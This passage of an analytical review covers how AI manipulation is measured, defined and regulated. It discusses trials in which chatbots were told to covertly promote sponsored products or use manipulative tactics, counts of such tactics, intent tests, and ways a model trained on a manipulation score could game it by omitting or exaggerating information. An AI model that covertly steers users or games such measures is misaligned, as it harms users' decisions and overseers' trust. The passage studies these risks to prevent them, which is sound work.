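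Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and people who weren't steered should have picked one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five models. The figures below are percentages, except in the last column, which gives percentage points.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in keeping the book after the reveal |
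|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 2.9 | −1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 | −3.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 | about −5 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5 | 35.1 | −5.0 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 | about −5 |

The chatbot with neutral descriptions is the most useful comparison because it had the same interface and also showed sponsored books first. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points, and the results didn't differ significantly between the five models. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people per condition, enough to detect a difference of 10 points, which is much smaller than this effect.

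Wording can't account for all of the 34.4 points. The persuasive chatbot described sponsored books with superlatives, but it also wrote about 67 more words on them than on other books, enough to add many facts about a plot, and it occasionally made something up. To isolate the effect of the wording, another group would have to read neutral restatements of the persuasive descriptions.

Disclosure did little to protect people. In one condition, Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5% still chose a sponsored product, compared with 61.2% without the disclosure. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a drop of about 12 points. The researchers ran the labelled condition in a separate study about two weeks after the first, so random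 assignment doesn't guarantee that the two groups were alike.

The detection score is the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Even with labels, the average score was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to what the chatbot was saying. Some participants may also have noticed the promotion but not considered it bias because it was openly labelled, which would lower the average score.

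To test whether people valued the book they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in its place. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the condition, and no two conditions differed significantly. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, because people who had merely given in would have taken the money.

The test can't show that the steering was harmless, though. Suppose a reader would have chosen a book worth $5 to her, but the chatbot steers her to one worth $2. She refuses the dollar either way, so the test records no change, but she is $3 worse off. To measure her loss, the researchers would need to know how she valued both books before the conversation. They could ask participants to price several books in advance, or let them exchange the chosen book for another at the end.

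After revealing which books were sponsored, the researchers offered the dollar again. The share of people who kept the book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion conditions. Only about a third had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that most people stood by their choice. Those who switched may have realised they didn't want the book, or they may have resented the trick. Resentment probably explains part of the drop, because the share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had described every book neutrally.

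### One-sided cards as the comparison

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the four experiments, which compares a persuasive AI with persuasive text that involves no AI. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

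Each participant rated their view on a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and rated their view again. A third of them turned over cards with arguments for one side. The others had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to promote one side. One version of the instruction directed Gemini to use manipulative tactics. The other gave only the goal and prohibited deception and invented misinformation.

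Participants then faced decisions with apparent consequences. In the policy study, they could sign a petition and give some or all of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the other two studies, they could ask to see an adviser, and invest a bonus or give up some of it for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know this until the end.

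Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the cards or the AI favoured. They counted it as strengthened if it began at the midpoint or on that side and moved further that way.

| Topic | AI compared with cards | Told to manipulate, compared with goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More beliefs strengthened and flipped, and more petitions signed | No significant difference |
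| Investment | More beliefs strengthened and flipped, and more bonuses invested | More beliefs strengthened |
| Supplements | More beliefs flipped if told to manipulate, but fewer strengthened if given only the goal | More beliefs flipped |

Because the cards also argued for one side, the experiment can't show how much the AI changed people's choices compared with no persuasion at all. Suppose 40% of patients would accept an operation without reading anything, 60% after reading one-sided cards and 65% after talking to the assistant. Comparing the assistant with the cards gives an effect of 5 points, although its full effect is 25. This may help explain the weak results for supplements. The cards in that study were presented as reviews from a focus group, and Akbulut and colleagues found them unusually effective.

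Comparing the two versions of the AI comes closer to isolating manipulative technique, since both pursued the same goal. But the instructions changed what the AI said as well as how it said it, because only one version was told not to deceive. The policy study detected no difference, but this doesn't establish that technique is irrelevant. The experiment averaged about 1,120 people per combination of topic and condition, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than 6 points, and each measure of belief used only some of them.

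Results differed by country on every measure, and India differed from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly caution that findings from one place may not apply elsewhere. But their test pooled the conditions within each country, so it shows only that people in India signed, gave or changed their views at different rates, which could happen even if the AI had the same effect everywhere.

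None of these outcomes measures harm to the participant. A person who changes their mind about high-speed rail may have heard a good argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". To measure harm, they would have needed to record each participant's goals and work out which fund or supplement best served those goals.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers count manipulative tactics in a model's output instead. Akbulut and colleagues did both, so the two measures can be compared. A language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The higher rate made no detectable difference to what people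 believed or did.

People were less likely to move towards the AI's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of tests, and participants' responses may have influenced which tactics the AI used. For example, if an assistant mentions a patient's children only after she has refused an operation twice, appeals to guilt will be correlated with failure even if each one makes her slightly more likely to give in.

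Salvi and colleagues' results show another way that counts can mislead. Nearly every persuasive conversation included extravagant praise for the sponsored books, and this praise had no significant association with the participant's choice. Praise may still have worked, since a tactic that hardly varies can't explain why some people bought and others didn't. The best predictors were caveats about the other books, followed by flat descriptions of them. A benchmark that measured only pressure and flattery would have missed both. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues tested existing detection programs, the programs mostly failed to predict how far people's beliefs moved.

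Benchmarks without human participants can't make this check. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, in four-turn conversations based on 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. Four models averaged more than 30 points in total. The study also rated how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement, and this rating had a correlation of −0.89 with the total score for tactics.

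That correlation is weaker evidence that the tactics work than it looks, because the user was simulated. GPT-4o also judged the conversations, so the result may partly reflect that model's tendency to treat manipulation as successful. The correlation comes from 65 averages, one for each model in each of five kinds of scenario, and averages usually correlate more strongly than individual conversations do. The counts of tactics may also depend on who is talking to the model. Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative tactics in conversations they generated with artificial participants than in conversations with people.

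A model's score on one task may not even predict how manipulative it is on another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios, including a negotiation, a debate and a sales conversation. Where possible, it compared the models' statements with known facts. For instance, a model acting as a seller answered five questions about a product, and its score was the share of answers that were false or misleading. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in sales, and across the first five tasks the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055, close to zero.

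Six models are too few to measure the correlation between any two tasks precisely, and the tasks were scored differently. The debate score, for example, measured how much a panel of AI jurors changed their beliefs, which depends on the debater's skill as well as its willingness to mislead. Still, Zaman and colleagues' results are a reason not to judge a medical assistant by its behavior in a sales test.

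A count of tactics can also rank two texts in the wrong order. If the assistant calmly and accurately mentions only the patient's favourable test result, it uses none of the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues looked for, but leads her to accept an operation with an expected payoff of −5. If it tells her she should be frightened of an operation with a 40% chance of success, it appeals to fear but saves her from a loss of 8.

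## Deciding whether a measured effect is manipulation

In the imagined trial with three groups, the wording of the assistant's text left readers worse off by 1.2 on average. That figure would be the same whether the developer trained the assistant to sell operations or the assistant just writes badly. Most people would call only the first case manipulation. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs to know why the assistant writes as it does and how the text affected its readers.

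"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" (Carroll et al., 2023) identifies four criteria that a definition might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Researchers can partly measure each one, but each misclassifies some cases.

### Incentives and intent

An AI system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decision, through the things it affects, to the reward. If a path from the assistant's text to its reward passes through the patient's decision, the assistant has an incentive to influence that decision. An assistant that earns a fee for each booking has this incentive. An assistant whose only reward is a satisfaction rating, given before the patient decides, has an incentive to influence her mood but not her decision.

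A test based on incentives alone would wrongly classify good maths tutoring as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that orders exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it ignored that incentive. The test can also miss manipulation, because a language model may learn to guilt-trip patients from its training data even though no patient's response ever affected its reward.

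A system may also have an incentive without having learned to act on it, which is why some definitions require intent. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a more exact test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The car's destruction was a side effect, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

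Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 2 when the patient books the operation, and she books only if the wording is upbeat. If she were certain to book either way, a neutral text would also earn 2 and the assistant would gain nothing from upbeat wording, so it used that wording to get the booking. A researcher could test this by telling the assistant that the patient has irrevocably agreed to the operation, then checking whether the tone changes.

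Now suppose the assistant earns 3 for a good rating and nothing for a booking, and only upbeat wording gets the good rating. Guaranteeing the booking wouldn't make the neutral text more rewarding, so the booking counts as a side effect under the test, even if the assistant could predict that its tone would lead patients into bad operations. If both outcomes were rewarded, neither alone would explain the wording, because upbeat wording would earn 5 and neutral wording with a guaranteed booking would earn only 2. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative equally good, and count everything in the set as intended.

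A developer could therefore pass a test of intent by rewarding good ratings and ignoring what patients do afterwards. The test can also fail in practice because it assumes that the system adapts whenever adapting would be advantageous. An assistant that stayed upbeat out of habit after the booking was certain would appear not to have intended the booking.

### A definition without intent

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, avoid the question of intent. They call an AI's communication manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the AI, and the response has at least one of three causes:

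- the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation
- the person adopted a faulty mental state
- the person was under pressure, facing a cost from the AI for not doing what it said

These causes correspond to the main philosophical accounts of manipulation. To separate manipulation from error, Kenton and colleagues require that the person's response benefit the AI, meaning that it raises the AI's score on its objective. Their definition covers the assistant that earns good ratings by giving patients false hope, because the rating is a response that benefits the assistant.

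Kenton and colleagues admit that the definition may be too broad. It includes frightening pictures of the effects of smoking, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that depend on a brief false belief. They accept this because, for safety, they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it helps the person. That is reasonable for a warning system, but a researcher who used the definition to count manipulative texts would need to exclude harmless cases such as jokes.

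Requiring a benefit can also make the definition too narrow. If an assistant copies guilt trips from its training data but gains nothing when patients give in, the definition classes its behaviour as an error rather than manipulation. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend examining the entire training setup, including the data as well as the objective.

### Covertness

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed any attempt to influence them, but the question may suggest that there was one, and people tend to agree with such suggestions. People can also misunderstand how the system works, as its designers sometimes do.

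A trial lets the researcher ask a more informative question. In the imagined trial, 50% of patients with an unfavourable scan accepted after the model's text and 15% after the neutral one. The researcher could show new participants both texts and ask how many people in a hundred would accept after each. If they guess 20 and 15, they recognise only 5 points of the 35-point difference. This would show how hard the influence is to detect when people are looking for it, and readers who see only one text would probably notice even less.

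Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Open guilt trips, which are also a problem for Susser and colleagues' definition, are neither, because the target gives in unwillingly but could still have refused. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, therefore treat covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but not a requirement. Covertness can also be too broad a criterion, since few people understand how any chatbot chooses its words, even when it plainly reports the results of a scan.

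### Harm by accident and help by stealth

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. A trial can estimate such harm, at least on average, but two cases show why harm shouldn't decide whether a text is manipulative.

In one case, the assistant describes an unfavourable scan as "not ruling out a good outcome", a phrase it learned from medical records. Patients take the phrase as encouragement, accept the operation with a 40% chance of success, and each lose 8. Nothing in the assistant's training favoured acceptance. The phrase is dangerous and the developer should remove it, but it is closer to an ambiguous label on a medicine bottle than to manipulation.

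In the other, a patient is so optimistic that she would accept the operation even after a plain report of the unfavourable scan. To prevent bad operations, the developer has trained the assistant to slip in a story about a failed one just before patients decide. She declines without realising why, and is 8 better off. If manipulation requires harm, this case does not count. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar disagreement over organ donation, where registering people by default greatly increases the number of donors, partly because opting out takes effort. Some people consider this beneficial manipulation, while others argue that it is still harmful because it overrides deliberation.

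The table applies the criteria to these cases and some of the earlier ones. The last column uses Kenton and colleagues' definition.

| Case | Incentive to change the decision or belief | Intended | Hidden from the reader | Harm | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbeat text about a bad scan, written to earn a booking fee | yes | yes | usually | yes | yes |
| The same text, written to earn a good rating | only to change her mood | rating only | usually | yes | yes |
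| Clumsy phrase about a bad scan | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Hidden story that prevents a bad operation | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Open guilt trip to earn a booking fee | yes | yes | no | depends on the scan | yes |
| Maths tutor that explains well | yes | yes | partly | no | no |

Harm is more useful for judging how serious manipulation is than for defining it. Before calling a text manipulative, a researcher should have evidence, besides the size of its effect, that it produced the reader's response through distortion, concealment or pressure. The researcher should also have evidence that the assistant's training or instructions favoured that kind of response, or at least the kind of tactic used. Without this evidence about training or instructions, the researcher can still report that the wording was harmful.

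### Leaving the choice out of the reward

It might be better to prevent the problem by never training an assistant to produce a particular choice. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and deliberately influencing it could easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method rewards an AI for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part.

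One example is a robot that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the robot can push them into a river. A robot with an ordinary objective pushes the person and earns 10. Under a path-specific objective, the robot calculates its reward as if its actions could not move the person off the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way.

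Suppose the assistant's reward is a clarity score from a panel of experts plus 2 for each booking. The neutral text scores 0.8 for clarity and the upbeat text 0.6. In the imagined trial, 47.5% of patients accepted after the neutral text and 70% after the upbeat one.

| Text | Ordinary reward | Reward with bookings fixed at the neutral rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 + 2 × 0.475 = 1.75 | 0.8 + 2 × 0.475 = 1.75 |
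| Upbeat | 0.6 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.00 | 0.6 + 2 × 0.475 = 1.55 |

Ordinary training favours the upbeat text. When the booking rate is fixed, the assistant has no incentive to talk patients into the operation, so training favours the clearer text.

The calculation depends on what would have happened by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting this default by simulating a policy that the designers trust, predicting how the delicate part would develop naturally, or freezing it at its starting value. They tried all three on a simulated recommender system, treating users' preferences as delicate. All three slowed the drift in preferences with comparable accuracy.

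They did not stop the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their tastes a little. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are also harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove. The method does not remove unintended effects such as those of clumsy wording. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that, beyond a single step, experiments generally can't identify the effects the method relies on without further assumptions. The method is therefore easier to apply to one answer than to a year of conversations.

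A more basic objection is that good explanations are also optimised for what the reader ends up believing. A doctor who wants a patient to understand that her chance is 80% will choose an example, check what she has understood and try again if necessary. If the patient's belief is treated as delicate, an assistant earns the same reward whether she ends up at 80% or stays at 60%, so it has no incentive to try again. Rewarding texts that experts judge to be clear doesn't solve this, because patients may still find them confusing.

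The objection defeats a ban on optimising for beliefs, but not a ban on optimising for a fixed choice. A developer could reward the assistant for how close the patient's belief comes to what the evidence supports. The assistant would then steer her towards believing the operation has an 80% chance of success after a favourable scan and a 40% chance after an unfavourable one, whereas a booking fee would lead it to steer her towards the operation in both cases. She could still be sensitive about failure. The developer would also have to decide which beliefs to check, since a patient may know her chance of success but nothing about the months of recovery. On disputed questions, whoever chooses the "accurate" answer also decides what the assistant argues for.

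### Two legal tests

Separating manipulation from ordinary influence is similarly difficult in European law. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, prohibits certain AI systems that cause people "to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against unfair selling since 2005, has almost the same phrase, but the two laws' other requirements differ.

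| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | anyone who markets, puts into service or uses the AI system | businesses dealing with consumers |
| Method | subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | misleading or aggressive practices, and others that fall short of professional diligence |
| Decision | any decision | decisions about a transaction, such as whether to buy |
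| Whose decision | a person or a group | the average consumer, or the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group |
| Harm | significant harm that has occurred or is reasonably likely | no separate proof of harm |

The directive would apply more naturally to a chatbot that secretly promotes e-books. A reader who buys a book worth $3 less to her than another has hardly suffered significant harm, but she has made a transaction she might not otherwise have made. Under the directive, a practice can be misleading if its overall presentation deceives people, even when the information is correct, or if it omits material information that the average consumer needs. The directive also blacklists some practices as unfair whatever their effect.

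An upbeat hospital chatbot that leads patients into operations with a 40% chance of success could more easily meet the AI Act's requirement of significant harm. The Act covers distortion that is either the "objective" or the "effect" of the system, so a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone aimed to distort patients' decisions. But the chatbot must also use a technique that is subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative", and this requirement probably excludes the clumsy phrase. Franklin and colleagues, commenting on a 2023 draft with nearly the same wording, proposed interpreting "purposefully manipulative" in terms of incentives, intent and covertness. Under that interpretation, the assistant that pursues good ratings is a borderline case.

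The Act's Recital 29, which helps to interpret the prohibition, narrows it further. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, we may not be able to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the AI system. Common, lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not manipulative in themselves. The page *Recital 29* reports that the wording has not changed since the Act was adopted.

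Both laws leave open what "otherwise" means. Because both also refer to impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, it is more sensible to compare the text with one that has the same purpose but neither the suspect technique nor the omission than with reading nothing. Compared with reading nothing, even an honest report of a favourable scan causes a decision that the patient would not otherwise have made. Compared with the text that lacks the technique and the omission, at least 35 of every 50 patients in the imagined trial who accepted despite an unfavourable scan would otherwise have declined. A court couldn't tell which ones, but the probability that any one of the 50 would have declined is at least 70%.

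The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the EU AI Act's prohibition on manipulation took effect on 2 February 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Paul, Weiss describes the prohibition as concerning covert influence and its effect on people's cognitive autonomy. On that reading, open guilt trips would be harder to include. The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that each case needs its own assessment. A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive relies on national enforcement. Amendments to it due to apply from 27 September 2026 concern environmental claims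 and product durability, and do not change its test of distorted decisions.

Slow influence is hard to fit into either test. The AI Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that it is unlikely to prevent the harm chatbots can do through months of seemingly insignificant conversations, for example by reinforcing a user's low mood. Franklin and colleagues point out that the draft of the Act they studied refers to distorted behaviour but not distorted preferences, so a system could change what people want long before anyone can point to a decision it affected. The adopted article also refers only to behaviour.

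### When the score becomes a target

Cheng and colleagues call for training methods that improve what they term rhetorical alignment. The obvious method would be to reward a model for a low wording loss, but a useful measurement can fail when it is used as a training target.

If the rational benchmark uses all the information the model had, a blank answer has a wording loss of 2, like any answer that leaves out the scan. If the benchmark uses only the text, a blank answer has zero loss and may score best. Cheng and colleagues' simulated gap misses omissions in this way, so training a model on it could reward withholding information.

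The same thing can happen with less perfect readers, as the figures from the imagined trial show.

| Text | Readers' average payoff | Loss against a rational reader of the text | Loss against everything the model knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | −0.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Upbeat | −0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Judged against the text alone, the blank answer beats the neutral one, although it leaves readers 1.6 worse off.

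Basing the benchmark on all the information the assistant had fixes this but creates other loopholes. For example, an assistant that never opens the scan file has no information about the scan, so the benchmark falls to 0 and a blank answer again gets a perfect score. The benchmark should therefore include information the assistant could easily have obtained.

Exaggerated text can also get a perfect score. Suppose the assistant calls every favourable scan "practically a guarantee" and every unfavourable one "a disaster waiting to happen". If every patient like the one in the example accepts after the first and declines after the second, they average 2 and the wording loss is zero. The neutral text, which leaves some patients undecided or mistaken, has a loss of 1. Training on the score would therefore favour the exaggerated text, even though it distorts beliefs and would frighten a bold patient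 out of an operation that was worth having at 40%. A developer could reduce this risk by also scoring the accuracy of beliefs and testing patients with different goals. Keeping at least one measure out of training would help show whether the model has learned to exploit the others.

Asking people to penalise manipulative answers has a similar weakness, because a manipulative answer may fool the person rating it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that someone other than the participant should evaluate a conversation. This would help with flattery and personal pressure, but a selective truth could still mislead an evaluator who doesn't know the scan result.

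### Harms behind an average benefit

Cheng and colleagues report a "net impact" for each model, which is its rate of corrections minus its rate of harmful flips. The SFT version of Tülu and Llama-3.1-8B had similar net impacts, at 8.6 and 8.0 points, but their harmful flip rates were 6.6% and 2.7%. With so few flips, that difference could be chance, but a hospital choosing between the models would still want to see the correction and harmful flip rates separately, especially if a harmful flip does more damage than a correction does good.

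A trial should also report results separately for groups that the text might affect differently. In the imagined trial, the model's text left readers 0.4 better off on average than no text, but the scan results show which readers it left worse off.

| Scan | Accept without text | Accept after model's text | Change in average payoff | Share of patients the text harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 30% | 90% | +2.4 | 0% to 10% |
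| Unfavourable | 30% | 50% | −1.6 | 20% to 50% |

The last column gives ranges because we can't observe the same patient's decision both with and without the text. Among patients with an unfavourable scan, the text must have led at least 20% to accept who would otherwise have declined. The share could be as high as 50% if everyone who would have accepted without the text declined after reading it. Publishing the range is more honest than presenting the 20% minimum as the share harmed.

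The developer could prevent the loss to patients with unfavourable scans without reducing the gain to the others. If it gave the neutral restatement only to patients with unfavourable scans, 15% of them would accept instead of 50%. On average, they would then be 1.2 better off than if they had read nothing, instead of 1.6 worse off, and patients with favourable scans would keep their gain of 2.4.
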